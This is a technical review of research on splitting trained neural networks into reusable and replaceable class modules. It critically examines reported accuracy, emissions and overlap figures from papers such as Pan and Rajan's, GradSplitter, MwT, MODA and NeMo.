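In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pan and Rajan tried to teach modules about classes they had not seen. They paired four CIFAR-10 classes with four CIFAR-100 classes, and the modules initially scored 12.06 points lower on average than new networks. (The individual results in their table average 12.71.) They then repeated tangling identification on each module, using images of the other module's class as negative examples. This reduced the gap to 7.63 points and improved 14 of the 16 pairs.

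The adjustment, called continuous learning, changes only which positions in the network a module switches off. The weights stay the same, and the "no" output is still an average over the old classes. A module can therefore reject a new class only by using features that the original network already detects. The adjustment also requires images from both datasets, which a developer who downloads someone else's modules may not have.

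Even the adjusted modules may have been worse than a trivial classifier. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class and CIFAR-100 has 100. If Pan and Rajan used them all, a classifier that always chose the CIFAR-10 class would score 90.9%. They do not state how many images of each class they used, but a test with 100 of each could produce only multiples of 0.5%, and most of the reported accuracies are not multiples of 0.5%. The original modules averaged 84.7% and fell below 90.9% on every pair. The adjusted modules averaged 89.8% and fell below 90.9% on 11 of 16 pairs, while the new networks averaged 97.4%.

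GradSplitter did better on a similar test. Qi and colleagues combined one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with one of the ten house-number digits in SVHN. They tried all 100 pairs with each of three network designs, using the best available module for each class. The composed models averaged 97.3% accuracy, 2.46 points below the 99.8% of newly trained networks, and made about twelve times as many mistakes.

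Pairs that included cats accounted for a large part of the loss. With the SimCNN design, they averaged 90%, compared with 98% for the other pairs. Cats were already a weak class, and the best SimCNN cat module had an F1-score of only 67% on CIFAR-10 itself. A new network has an easier task because it can tell a cat from a 7 just by separating pictures of animals from pictures of house numbers, a distinction the modules had no chance to learn.

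The pattern of low scores for matching positions does not appear here. SimCNN pairs with matching positions averaged 96.8%, and the other pairs averaged 97.1%. This makes it more likely that the 2020 pattern came from Pan and Rajan's procedure or test program.

### Carbon emissions

If reuse costs some accuracy, its main attraction is that it avoids training. In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pan and Rajan estimated the carbon emissions this saves. They measured the power drawn by the processor and memory of a desktop computer, then calculated

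emissions in pounds = 0.954 × 1.58 × hours × watts/1,000.

The factor 1.58 allows for the extra electricity a data centre uses, for example for cooling, and 0.954 is the emissions in pounds per kilowatt-hour. The experiments compared two approaches: training a network and using it to classify the test images, and classifying the same images with existing modules.

Training for a fixed number of passes through the data produced 23.7 times as much carbon as reuse. The ratio falls to 18.3 if training is counted only up to the point where it produced the best network. For replacing a module, the corresponding ratios were 42 and 31.5. The paper's abstract gives a single figure of about 37 but doesn't explain how it follows from these.

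The ratios exclude the one-time emissions from decomposing the original network. Pan and Rajan put these at 116 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent for CIFAR-10, 371 for CIFAR-100 and 3,800 for the ImageNet subset. They describe the first two figures as well below the emissions from training a new network. If so, reusing the modules would offset those emissions almost immediately. They acknowledge that the emissions for ImageNet are high, so a developer would need to reuse those modules many times to offset them.

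The absolute figures are hard to believe. By the formula, 3,800 pounds corresponds to about 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity used by the computer. At 100 watts, a plausible draw for a desktop processor and its memory, the computer would have to run continuously for nearly three years to use that much. The units may be wrong. If the same error affects every figure, the ratios could still be right.

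### Time to decompose and run the modules

Qi and colleagues make a similar case based on time. Decomposing one SimCNN trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on SVHN takes 146 minutes, and the modules can form 100 two-class classifiers. Training 100 new networks instead takes 250 minutes, at 150 seconds each. By this calculation, decomposition saves time only if a developer needs at least 59 of the classifiers.

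It also counts only two source networks. In the accuracy test, Qi and colleagues chose the best modules from ten networks for each dataset. Decomposing all 20 would take about 1,460 minutes, nearly six times as long as training the 100 new networks, which were also more accurate. The comparison would be more favourable to reuse for tasks where training takes days, or where the developer has no access to the training images.

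Modules can also need more computation each time they run. If training a new network took an hour on the same machine, running two modules with Pan and Rajan's published 2022 program would use up the time saved after about 40,000 images. GradSplitter's modules are far more efficient, but on CIFAR-10 two of them still need 8–16% more arithmetic than the whole original network.

Developers can avoid this overhead when the modules come from one network. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* merges them layer by layer and includes each shared unit only once, so the merged network is never larger than the original. Modules from different networks share no units, so the base-twelve classifier has to run twelve modules on every image, whereas the full digit and letter networks would need only one run each.

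## Replacement experiments: swapping the module for one class

A replacement module has to improve one class in a classifier that already works, without harming the other classes. Replacement is a stricter test than reuse, and closer to Parnas's idea of a module that can change drastically while the other modules stay the same.

The module with the highest probability of yes determines the answer, so replacing the module for 5 changes an answer only if the old module gave the highest probability for that image or the new one does. The other nine modules still rank in the same order for each image, but an image previously assigned to any of their classes may now be labeled 5.

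Replacing a module can change overall accuracy in two ways, by changing how many images of its class are found and how many other images are mislabeled as that class. Suppose a test set has 100 images of each digit, and the old module finds 80 of the 5s and mislabels 10 other images as 5s. The new module finds 95 but mislabels 40, including 30 that were classified correctly before. Recall, the share of real 5s found, rises from 80% to 95%. Precision, the share of "5" answers that are right, falls from 89% to 70%. Overall accuracy drops by 1.5 points, which hides the new module's improvement at finding 5s.

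### Swaps between fully connected networks

Pan and Rajan replaced modules in their single-hidden-layer networks, one at a time, with modules for the same class from the networks with four hidden layers. All figures in the table are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Before the swap | Mean of ten swaps | Best swap | All ten modules from the deeper network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 94.90 | 94.13 | 95.11 | 96.75 |
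| FMNIST (clothes) | 85.93 | 85.50 | 85.98 | 87.95 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 76.03 | 75.15 | 76.90 | 83.63 |
| EMNIST (letters) | 89.01 | 87.65 | 89.36 | 95.33 |

They report that 10 of the 40 swaps raised accuracy and that accuracy fell by 0.76 points on average. Their individual results look slightly worse, with 7 gains (or 9, using the baseline for clothes that they give elsewhere) and an average drop of about 0.85 points.

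On Japanese characters, replacing all ten modules with those from the deeper network would raise accuracy by 7.6 points, but replacing only one lowers it by 0.9 points on average. The deeper network's modules work well together but badly when mixed with the other network's, probably because the two networks' scores differ in scale. A developer would also have no reason to make these swaps, since the deeper network recognises the same ten classes and is more accurate than every patched version.

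Pan and Rajan's other test is closer to a real repair. They trained a digit network on 500 examples of the digit 5 and 6,000 of every other digit, and its accuracy was 96.82%. They then cut it into modules and replaced the module for 5 with the one from MNIST-4, their digit network with four hidden layers. Accuracy rose to 98.66%, which is 184 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. They give no results by digit, but this swap can only change answers to or from 5, and a network trained on few 5s is unlikely to predict 5 too often. Most of the 184 are therefore probably 5s that the original network missed.

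The same MNIST-4 module lowered accuracy from 94.90% to 93.68% when Pan and Rajan put it into the ordinary network with one hidden layer. Replacement apparently helps only when the fault it corrects is large enough to outweigh the harm from the mismatch. Even in the successful case, they did not try simpler remedies. A network trained on few 5s tends to score them too low, so adding a constant to its 5 logit might have recovered some of them. Using the 5 output of the whole MNIST-4 network might have recovered as many as the module did.

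### Replacing a digit with a letter

Pan and Rajan also replaced digit modules with modules for letters or Japanese characters. They tried 100 combinations of each kind and compared them with new networks trained on the same ten classes. The composed models were 1.62 points less accurate on average with letters and 5.44 points less accurate with Japanese characters.

When a letter replaces a digit, much of the loss comes from the digit 8. Replacing 8 with any letter except B left the composed model 6 to 8 points behind the new network, while the average loss for the other nine digits was 1.1 points. Pan and Rajan do not discuss this.

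These results also make the strangely low scores for classes in matching positions in the reuse experiments seem more likely to come from a fault in the two-module test than from a real weakness in the modules. In that test, the modules for 9 and J scored 61.8% as a pair, which means about 690 mistakes on roughly 1,800 images. A classifier that contains both modules should repeat those mistakes, which would limit its accuracy to about 93%. But the model with J in place of 4 contains both modules and scored 95.5%. The scores of 61.8% and 95.5% cannot both be right if the two experiments used the same modules and images.

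### Swaps between convolutional networks

In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan replaced ten modules per dataset, one at a time, with modules from a more accurate network. Top-1 accuracy was on average 0.7 points higher than with the original modules.

| Dataset | Original network (%) | Modules before the swap (%) | Mean after the swap (%) | Swaps that raised accuracy |
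|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 80.0 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.5 | 41.2 | 41.1 | 0 of 10 |
| ImageNet subset | 31.8 | 31.5 | about 32.4 | 10 of 10 |

On CIFAR-10, splitting the network into modules had lowered accuracy by 6.7 points, and the swaps recovered 1.4 of those points. The best patched version reached 80.9%, still well below the developer's original network. The new modules came from a ResNet-20 that scored 87.1% before it was split.

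The gain on the ImageNet subset is hard to explain. The modules made about 6,850 mistakes across 200 classes, so the average module missed 34 images of its own class and gave false positives on 34 others. Even a perfect replacement for an average module would correct only 68 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.7 points, but the swaps gained about 0.9 points on average and as much as 1.8.

The top-5 results for CIFAR-10 are even stranger. Accuracy was 98.1% before the swaps and 100% after every one of them. At best, the correct class for a missed image ranks sixth, and replacing the module for a lower-ranked class cannot lift it into the top five, so every missed image should stay wrong after at least one of the ten swaps. Something other than the one module must have changed between the tests, perhaps the set of test images. The average top-5 gain of 1.0 point depends heavily on these figures,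 and the same problem may affect the top-1 results.

Pan and Rajan then replaced CIFAR-10 modules with modules for CIFAR-100 classes, in 16 combinations. Top-1 accuracy was 2.5 points higher than that of newly trained networks, and top-5 accuracy was 7.1 points lower. Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy on the new class, which made up only about 1% of the test if Pan and Rajan used all the test images. In that case, a replacement module that never gave a positive output would have lowered accuracy by only about one point.

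The recurrent networks described earlier did worse, losing 7.16 points on average across all the replacements that Imtiaz and colleagues tried in classification tasks.

### The Google Photos reconstruction

Pan and Rajan's most serious example of a fault worth repairing is the Google photo mislabelling described earlier. To imitate it, they added two classes, person and gorilla, to the 200 in their ImageNet subset, trained a network on all 202 and tried four repairs:

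- They trained a second network for 100 more passes through the data and used its gorilla module as a replacement.
- They trained a small network on only people and gorillas and used its gorilla module as a replacement.
- They removed the gorilla module.
- They kept the original classifier, but whenever it answered "person" or "gorilla", they had the two modules from the small network check the answer.

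| Version | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original network | 26.6 |
| Its modules, before any repair | 26.0 |
| Gorilla module from the longer-trained network | 27.2 |
| Gorilla module from the two-class network | 25.0 |
| Gorilla module removed | 24.0 |
| Second check by the two-class modules | 25.3 |

Pan and Rajan conclude that replacing and reusing modules "can solve the problem", but they report only overall accuracy. They never count how many photographs of people the classifier labelled as gorillas before or after the repairs, and they do not show that the original network made this mistake. They treat the longer-trained network as free of the fault because its overall accuracy was 1.8 points higher.

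Labeling people as gorillas, the harmful error, would barely affect overall accuracy. If the person class had 50 test images, like the other classes in the dataset, correcting ten such mistakes would raise accuracy by a tenth of a point. The differences in the table are many times larger, so they must come mostly from other images. A repaired classifier could have higher overall accuracy and still label more people as gorillas. The second check could introduce the error by changing a correct "person" label to "gorilla".

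Only removing the module is certain to stop the label from appearing. Google blocked the label without using modules, and it also blocked "chimpanzee" and "monkey", presumably because swapping one of these labels for another would not fix the problem. To test the other three options, Pan and Rajan would have needed to count the wrong labels given to photographs of people. They would also have needed to report error rates by skin tone, which a general "person" class does not record, because the original complaint concerned a Black woman.

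Imtiaz and colleagues' translation example has a similar gap. The Estonian sentence "ta on arst" does not specify a gender, but Google's translator rendered it as "He is a doctor". They propose replacing the Estonian–English module with an unbiased one, but their BLEU scores would hardly change if the translator chose a different pronoun.

### Patching a weak network

Qi and colleagues designed a replacement test in which the strong network could not be used in place of the weak one, because the two share only the target class. CNNSplitter or GradSplitter extracts the module for that class from the strong network, and the weak network is not split.

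To classify an image, they run both the weak network and the module on it. They convert the weak network's scores to probabilities with softmax and rescale the module's score by its range on training images of the target class, as described earlier. Then they replace the weak network's probability for the target class with the module's rescaled score and choose the class with the highest value.

Suppose a weak network assigns a photograph of a cat probabilities of 0.50 for apple, 0.30 for cat and 0.20 for bed. If the cat module's rescaled score is 0.6, it replaces the 0.30, and the answer changes from apple to cat. If the weak network had given apple 0.90, the answer would have stayed apple. An image whose raw score is below the module's training range gets a negative rescaled score, so the patched network can never classify it as a cat. The rescaled score and the probabilities it is compared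 with measure different things, although both run from about 0 to 1.

Qi and colleagues made networks weak in three ways:

- Networks that were too simple had two or four convolutional layers instead of 12 or 13.
- Underfitted networks stopped training after half the number of passes that gave the best result.
- Overfitted networks trained without dropout and two other standard safeguards, so they learned the training images almost perfectly but did much worse on new ones.

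For photographs, Qi and colleagues combined nine CIFAR-100 classes, such as apple, bed and clock, with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn. For house numbers, they combined the digits 6 to 9 with each of 0 to 4. They used two network designs and three kinds of weakness, which gave 90 weak networks. The table shows the average changes with GradSplitter's modules, in percentage points, calculated from their results.

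| Weakness | Precision | Recall | F1-score | Accuracy on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too simple | +11.10 | −1.94 | +3.95 | +1.62 |
| Underfitted | +25.42 | +17.48 | +24.51 | +2.58 |
| Overfitted | +14.89 | −0.68 | +5.96 | +1.35 |
| **All** | +17.13 | +4.95 | +11.47 | +1.85 |

CNNSplitter's modules gave smaller gains of 12.54 points in precision, 2.14 in recall and 7.52 in F1-score. Accuracy on the other classes rose by 1.18 points. These results are much better than those from Pan and Rajan's swaps, and they include the per-class measurements needed to evaluate a repair.

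The average gain in recall comes entirely from underfitted networks, some of which hardly recognised the target class. One found only 5% of the ships, and CNNSplitter's patch raised this to 63%. Networks that were too simple or overfitted found slightly fewer images of the target class after GradSplitter's patch. Overconfidence may be the reason, since an overfitted network often gives its top class a probability near 1, which the module's score can't exceed.

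Accuracy on the other classes improved in 83 of the 90 networks with GradSplitter. Qi and colleagues explain that the weak network had mistaken some images of these classes for the target class, and the patch corrected those errors. But this measure leaves out images of the target class, so a patch that never predicted that class would get the best possible result. When recall falls while precision and accuracy on other classes rise, part of the change may come from predicting the target class less often. Lowering the weak network's own score for that class would have the same effect without a module. F1-scores rose in every group, which suggests that the modules also distinguish the target class better, but Qi and colleagues do not test the simpler adjustment of lowering the score.

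The benefit may also depend on which weak networks are patched. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* retested CNNSplitter's patches on a different set of weak networks, and accuracy on the target class rose by only 0.91 points on average.

### Repair or second detector

A patch leaves the weak network's weights unchanged. The network still computes its faulty score for the target class, but the patched classifier does not use it. The module runs beside the network as a second detector, and a rule determines when to use the output of each. Each further patch adds another detector. In Qi and colleagues' tests, one patch raised graphics memory use from about 1.7 to 2.6 gigabytes.

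A developer can easily undo this arrangement, and it cannot change how the weak network ranks the other classes against one another. But it does not require the weak network to be modular, because only the strong network is cut, and that is needed only to make the detector smaller. Qi and colleagues do not report what happens if the whole strong network supplies the score for the target class, with the same rescaling. Cutting slightly lowered accuracy in most of their strong networks, so the uncut version might well patch better, though it would use more memory.

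Pan and Rajan do cut the weak network into modules, but their swap does not remove everything the network learned about the faulty class. Each module also recognises other classes, partly so that it can reject them. When they replaced the weak network's module for 5, the other nine therefore kept whatever the network had learned about 5s from 500 examples. If the module for 3 wrongly accepts some 5s, it still does so after the swap, and the new module can correct the answer only by giving those 5s a higher probability.

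## Training experiments: networks trained to separate by class

If a developer merges two CNNSplitter modules and stores their shared kernels only once, the result contains about 80% of the original network. Merging five modules brings this to 98%. Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023), who measured this in *Modularizing while Training*, argue that the overlap comes from how the original network was trained. Ordinary training penalises only wrong answers, so nothing discourages a network from using the same kernels for every class. Their method, MwT, adds a penalty for this sharing during training. The paper won a distinguished paper award at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in April 2024.

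### Mask generators and two extra losses

MwT attaches a small extra layer, called a mask generator, to each convolutional layer. The generator takes the convolutional layer's input, averaged over all positions, and outputs a number for each kernel that is at least 0 and less than 1. The network multiplies each kernel's feature map by its number, so a zero switches the kernel off. Unlike GradSplitter's masks, these numbers change from one image to the next.

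Training compares the masks by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. For lists without negative numbers, the similarity is 0 if no unit is active in both and 1 if one list is a multiple of the other. The full loss is

loss = cross-entropy + α × (1 − mean similarity within classes) + β × mean similarity between classes.

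Software engineers say that a good module has high cohesion, meaning that its parts belong together, and low coupling with other modules. Qi and colleagues therefore call the second term the cohesion loss and the third the coupling loss. Both help keep modules small, although neither measures size. The coupling loss makes masks smaller because large masks cannot avoid overlapping. The cohesion loss keeps images of one class from using many different sets of kernels, which would make the class's module large.

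After training, Qi and colleagues run each class's training images through the network. For each class's module, they keep the kernels whose mask value is above zero for more than 90% of those images, and delete the other kernels and all the mask generators. This takes 18 seconds on average, compared with almost three hours for CNNSplitter's search, but training takes 107 minutes instead of 53.

A generator can choose kernels by class only if its input distinguishes the classes. The first generator receives just three numbers, the image's average red, green and blue values, so the earliest kernels have little chance to specialise.

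The table shows the results for eight networks. The accuracies are for whole networks.

| Network | Ordinary training (%) | MwT training (%) | Kernels kept per module (%) | Overlap (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.29 | 90.86 | 17.3 | 0.18 (0.09) |
| VGG16, SVHN | 95.84 | 94.74 | 14.2 | 0.22 (0.08) |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 93.39 | 91.59 | 24.7 | 0.24 (0.14) |
| ResNet18, SVHN | 95.84 | 95.95 | 25.9 | 0.31 (0.15) |
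| SimCNN, CIFAR-10 | 89.77 | 88.84 | 11.6 | 0.14 (0.06) |
| SimCNN, SVHN | 95.41 | 93.56 | 11.9 | 0.14 (0.06) |
| ResCNN, CIFAR-10 | 90.41 | 89.82 | 21.5 | 0.28 (0.12) |
| ResCNN, SVHN | 95.06 | 93.88 | 13.4 | 0.33 (0.07) |

MwT training lowers accuracy by 1.1 points on average and produces far smaller modules than CNNSplitter, whose modules kept 57% of the kernels. MwT's modules also overlap less because they are small. In nearly every network, though, their overlap is about twice the chance value or more, while CNNSplitter's modules overlapped about as much as random ones. Shared early layers could explain why MwT's overlap is above chance, but the paper doesn't report overlap for separate layers.

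The paper also overstates the improvement in overlap. It lists CNNSplitter's overlap as 0.58, but that appears to be the Jaccard distance between the modules, which would make their overlap 0.42. Only 0.42 fits the paper's finding that two merged CNNSplitter modules hold 80% of the kernels.

### Reusing MwT modules

To build a classifier for some of the classes, Qi and colleagues merge the modules, attach a new output layer and train the merged network for about five more passes over images of those classes. They then compare it with the original network on the same classes, which most earlier reuse experiments did not do. The results are averages for VGG16 and ResNet18.

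| Classes | Original network (%) | Merged modules (%) | Kernels kept (%) | Arithmetic needed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.25 | 99.25 | 34 | 20 |
| 5 | 96.34 | 95.68 | 64 | 53 |
| 9 | 94.50 | 93.39 | 81 | 67 |

The merged modules never beat the uncut network on average, even after their extra training. They save computation, but most of that saving disappears as the number of classes grows.

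The extra training is essential. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* omitted it when testing MwT in the VGG16 reuse experiment described earlier. The modules averaged 47.9% accuracy on subsets of the CIFAR-10 classes, more than 40 points below the ordinary network, and 6.8% on CIFAR-100, more than 70 points below. Deleting the mask generators may be partly responsible. During training, every feature map is multiplied by a value below 1, but after the deletion the surviving maps reach the next layer at full strength. A few more training passes let the network adjust. Qi and colleagues intended these passes to be part of the method, so the test shows how much MwT depends on them rather than how accurate its finished classifiers are.

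### MODA's three losses

The same study, published at ICSE in 2026, introduced MODA, which needs no mask generators. MODA applies its losses directly to activations, the outputs of neurons after ReLU. In each layer it computes

- affinity loss: L_aff = 1 − mean cosine similarity between images of the same class
- dispersion loss: L_dis = mean cosine similarity between images of different classes
- compactness loss: L_com = mean, over images, of the sum of the activations

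and averages each over the layers. The full loss is cross-entropy + L_aff + L_dis + 0.3 × L_com.

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and two images of cats and two of dogs produce these activations:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The squares in every row add up to 25, so every ‖a‖ is 5. The similarity of the two cats is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.96. The dogs have the same similarity, so L_aff is 0.04. The four pairs of a cat and a dog have similarities of 0.48, 0.64, 0.36 and 0.48, so L_dis, their mean, is 0.49. L_dis is above 0 only because neuron 2 fires for both animals. If the dogs activated neuron 4 instead of neuron 2, L_dis would fall to 0 and L_aff would stay at 0.04.

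The compactness loss is 7 either way. It is meant to remove weak activations, which barely affect cosine similarity. Suppose the dogs now use neurons 3 and 4, but neuron 3 also outputs 0.1 for every cat. L_dis rises only from 0 to about 0.01, yet neuron 3 fires for all the cats and would end up in their module. L_com penalises total activation, not the number of active neurons, but its constant gradient pushes small values like this one to exactly zero. Across the networks tested, adding it made modules 17.8% smaller on average and lowered reuse accuracy by about 0.2 points.

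To extract a module, MODA keeps every neuron that fires for at least 90% of the class's training images. In a convolutional layer, it averages each kernel's feature map and treats the average as one neuron's output. In the table above, the cat module would keep neurons 1 and 2, and the dog module neurons 2 and 3. Pan and Rajan had to restore neurons so that each module could reject other classes, but a MODA module outputs only the logit for its own class. When modules are merged, their logits are directly comparable because the modules come from the same network.

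### Module size and overlap

The study tested MODA on VGG16, ResNet18 and MobileNet, a convolutional network designed to be small. The datasets were SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two ImageNet subsets, one with 100 random classes and one with 100 breeds of dog. Before modules were extracted, the networks trained with MODA averaged 83.7% accuracy, compared with 83.9% for ordinary training and 63.0% for MwT. Much of MwT's drop in accuracy came from MobileNet, where it averaged only 32% and results varied widely between runs. MODA took 22% less training time than MwT on average, but 33% more than ordinary training.

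The abstract gives best-case figures for the modules themselves, with up to 24 times fewer weights and 37 times less overlap than MwT. The introduction gives a module size "as low as" 2.1% and an overlap of 1.4%, both for VGG16 on SVHN. Over all 15 combinations of network and dataset, the mean size is 30% and the mean overlap is 27%, although the median module keeps only 9% of the weights.

The study also defines overlap unusually, as the weights two modules share divided by all the weights in the network. By this measure, two small modules have low overlap even if they are identical. On SVHN, two VGG16 modules each keep 2.1% of the network and share 1.4%, so two thirds of each module also belongs to the other. Their Jaccard index is about 0.5, compared with 0.01 expected by chance.

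The next table gives module size as a percentage of the network's weights. The figures in brackets are approximate Jaccard indices, calculated from the published averages.

| Dataset | VGG16 | ResNet18 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.1 (0.50) | 9.1 (0.54) | 6.7 (0.41) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (0.35) | 8.1 (0.51) | 8.9 (0.33) |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.9 (0.40) | 22.7 (0.47) | 13.4 (0.40) |
| ImageNet, random classes | 8.8 (0.78) | 98.2 (0.98) | 84.3 (0.90) |
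| ImageNet, dog breeds | 7.9 (0.88) | 99.1 (1.00) | 72.7 (0.95) |

Most of the sharing is in the early layers. In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, pairs of modules share over 99% of the weights in the first three convolutional layers and less than 0.15% in the last three. The later layers may again look separate only because the modules keep so little of them. Two random selections of 4% of a layer's weights would share, on average, 0.16% of the layer's weights.

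On the ImageNet subsets, the separation largely disappears. The ResNet18 modules are almost full copies of the network. VGG16's modules are small, but two dog-breed modules share about 94% of their weights. The small size may mostly reflect how VGG16's weights are distributed between its layers. The network has 34.0 million weights for small images and 134.7 million for ImageNet, and the increase is all in the fully connected layers, because convolution kernels do not grow with the image. The convolutional layers therefore hold only about 11% of the larger network's weights, so a module with 8% of the network's weights could still contain most of the convolutional ones.

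### Reusing MODA modules

MODA's best reuse results are for CIFAR-100. In the same experiment, merged VGG16 modules averaged 78.2% without further training, the same as the ordinary network and 31 points above GradSplitter's modules. On CIFAR-10, MODA scored 94.5%, slightly below the ordinary network and GradSplitter's modules, but its modules were less than a twentieth the size of GradSplitter's.

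MODA's merged CIFAR-10 classifiers also had 71% fewer weights than MwT's, but needed only 6% less arithmetic. On CIFAR-100, they needed 14.5% more arithmetic than MwT's. MwT does not select neurons in the fully connected layers, which hold 56% of this network's weights but account for only about 6% of its arithmetic. MODA cuts those layers too, so it greatly reduces storage but has little effect on computation.

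### Replacement with a calibration layer

For the replacement test, a strong network, either VGG16 or ResNet18, was trained on five classes. A weak network, the five-layer LeNet-5, was trained on the other five plus a target class taken from the strong network's five. The weak network was either overfitted by training it on a tenth of the images or underfitted by stopping training after ten passes.

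The study compared two ways of using the strong network's module for the target class. The first was CNNSplitter's rule, which Qi and colleagues had used to patch weak networks. The second, MODA's rule, replaces the weak network's logit for that class with the module's and feeds all six logits through a new calibration layer. That layer trains for three to five passes over the weak network's training images, while all other weights stay fixed. The study tested both rules on the same MODA modules. The table shows the mean changes in accuracy, in percentage points, calculated from the individual results.

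| Dataset | CNNSplitter's rule, target class | CNNSplitter's rule, other classes | MODA's rule, target class | MODA's rule, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20 swaps | +0.6 | +2.0 | +12.0 | +3.5 |
| SVHN, 20 swaps | −1.1 | +1.1 | +3.0 | +0.5 |
| All 40 swaps | −0.3 | +1.5 | +7.5 | +2.0 |

The study's introduction gives target-class gains of 12.04 points for MODA and 0.91 for CNNSplitter. The 12.04 is an average for CIFAR-10 only, and the 0.91 does not match the individual results for either dataset. MODA's rule still did better in 39 of the 40 swaps.

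This advantage comes entirely from the calibration layer, because the modules were identical. The layer learns from labelled images of all six classes, so it might improve a weak network even without a new module. In the underfitted CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy on the five other classes rose by 6.8 points, compared with 0.3 in the overfitted ones. The study attributes such gains to images that the weak network had mistaken for the target class. But a network that stopped training after ten passes would probably improve with a few more, even if they trained only one small layer. Training the same layer on the weak network's original logits would show how much the module adds.

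### Extending MwT to Transformers

MwT selects convolution kernels, which Transformers mostly lack. A vision Transformer divides an image into patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers, and processes the lists in a series of blocks called encoders. Each encoder has attention layers, which combine information from different patches, and ordinary layers, which process each patch separately. Attention layers consist of parallel units called heads, but these are too few to divide among classes. If 96 heads in 12 layers were divided among ten modules, each module would get about ten heads and have none in at least two layers.

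Bi, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NeMo*, select single neurons instead, of which their Transformers have 41,472. They keep MwT's mask generators but change the loss. For each pair of classes, they divide the mean similarity of the masks by 0.2 and exponentiate it before averaging over pairs. A pair with a similarity of 0.9 then contributes about 90 and a pair with 0.1 only 1.6, so training concentrates on the classes that share the most neurons. If K is this average and C is the corresponding average for similarity within classes, the loss is

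loss = cross-entropy − α × log(C/(C + K)).

The table compares this method, NeMo, with MwT, which Bi and colleagues adapted to select neurons in the Transformers. "Kept" is the percentage of kernels or neurons in each module.

| Networks | Ordinary accuracy (%) | MwT accuracy (%) | MwT kept | MwT overlap | NeMo accuracy (%) | NeMo kept | NeMo overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 convolutional | 93.50 | 92.41 | 17.55 | 0.23 | 92.59 | 12.80 | 0.20 |
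| 4 Transformers | 86.31 | 80.03 | 26.37 | 0.25 | 84.83 | 11.05 | 0.16 |

The abstract reports that NeMo improves accuracy by 1.72 points and makes modules 58.10% smaller. The accuracy figure is an average over all 12 networks, but the size figure covers only the Transformers. On convolutional networks, NeMo gains just 0.18 points and its modules are 27% smaller. About two thirds of the gain on Transformers comes from one network, whose accuracy MwT reduced from 95.29% to 78.74%. The Transformers were also weak, reaching only 77–78% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training.

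NeMo reuses modules as MwT does, with a new output layer and further training. It leaves the first encoder whole to protect accuracy. Transformer classifiers for two classes kept 14% of the weights, needed 17% of the arithmetic and averaged 96.6% accuracy. Classifiers for all ten classes kept 52% of the weights.

Bi and colleagues also tried dividing networks by something other than image class. They trained CodeBERT, a language model for program code, to use different neurons for six programming languages. The Java module kept 44% of the neurons. After further training to detect duplicated code, it scored 96.55%, compared with 98.57% for the whole model, so it made more than twice as many errors. In a network that locates objects in aerial photographs, the modules overlapped by 0.78. Bi and colleagues suggest that these neurons are harder to divide because locating an object depends heavily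 on its surroundings.

The method adds 30–70% to training time, and its accuracy falls as the number of classes grows. Bi and colleagues had this problem with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and explain that each class then has fewer neurons available. The journal version of *NeMo* appeared in May 2026.

### Comparison with ordinary training

MwT, MODA and NeMo show that training can make a network use partly different units for different classes, though this usually lowers accuracy by a point or two and takes between a third more and twice as much training time. They don't show that networks separate this way on their own, and Qi and colleagues' measurements suggest otherwise. Their ordinary VGG16 used most of its kernels for every image throughout training, and the overlap between classes stayed high. With MwT's losses, the overlap fell quickly during the first 50 passes.

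Small modules, however, do not require special training. SeaM cut an ordinary VGG-16 to 4.1% of its weights for a single CIFAR-10 class, not far from MODA's 2.7%. The two figures are only roughly comparable because SeaM removes single weights and trains a new output layer. A closer test would apply MODA's 90% rule to an ordinary network. The study notes that this is possible but gives no results for it.

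All three methods also look for separation between single neurons or kernels, which they assign to classes using class labels. Other methods train specialised modules differently. They include *CORTEX* (2026), for language models, and *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), which doesn't use class labels to choose a module. Ordinary networks may also contain separation that neuron masks miss. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) found a recurrent network in which no grouping of single neurons separated motion from colour, but learned combinations of neurons did.

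## Tests near decision boundaries and of overlap between modules

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues asked when a trained network can be decomposed. They defined a valid decomposition as one that gives the same answers as the original network on hard inputs, and whose modules overlap little and are clearly smaller than the original. They tested four combinations of network and dataset, and only one met all the conditions.

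These tests measure how often the composed modules agree with the original classifier, instead of their accuracy, the main measure in most earlier studies. Agreement is a stricter requirement because accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change.

### Changes that accuracy hides

If the original and the composed model each classify 87 of 100 images correctly, they could make the same 13 mistakes, or they could make mistakes on different images and disagree on 26. In general, the share of inputs on which two models disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models with 99% accuracy must therefore agree on at least 98% of inputs. For weak networks, the error rates can add up to 100% or more, which sets no limit on disagreement. Pan and Rajan's ResNet-32 for CIFAR-100 scored 44.5% before cutting and 41.2% after, so the two versions could disagree on every image.

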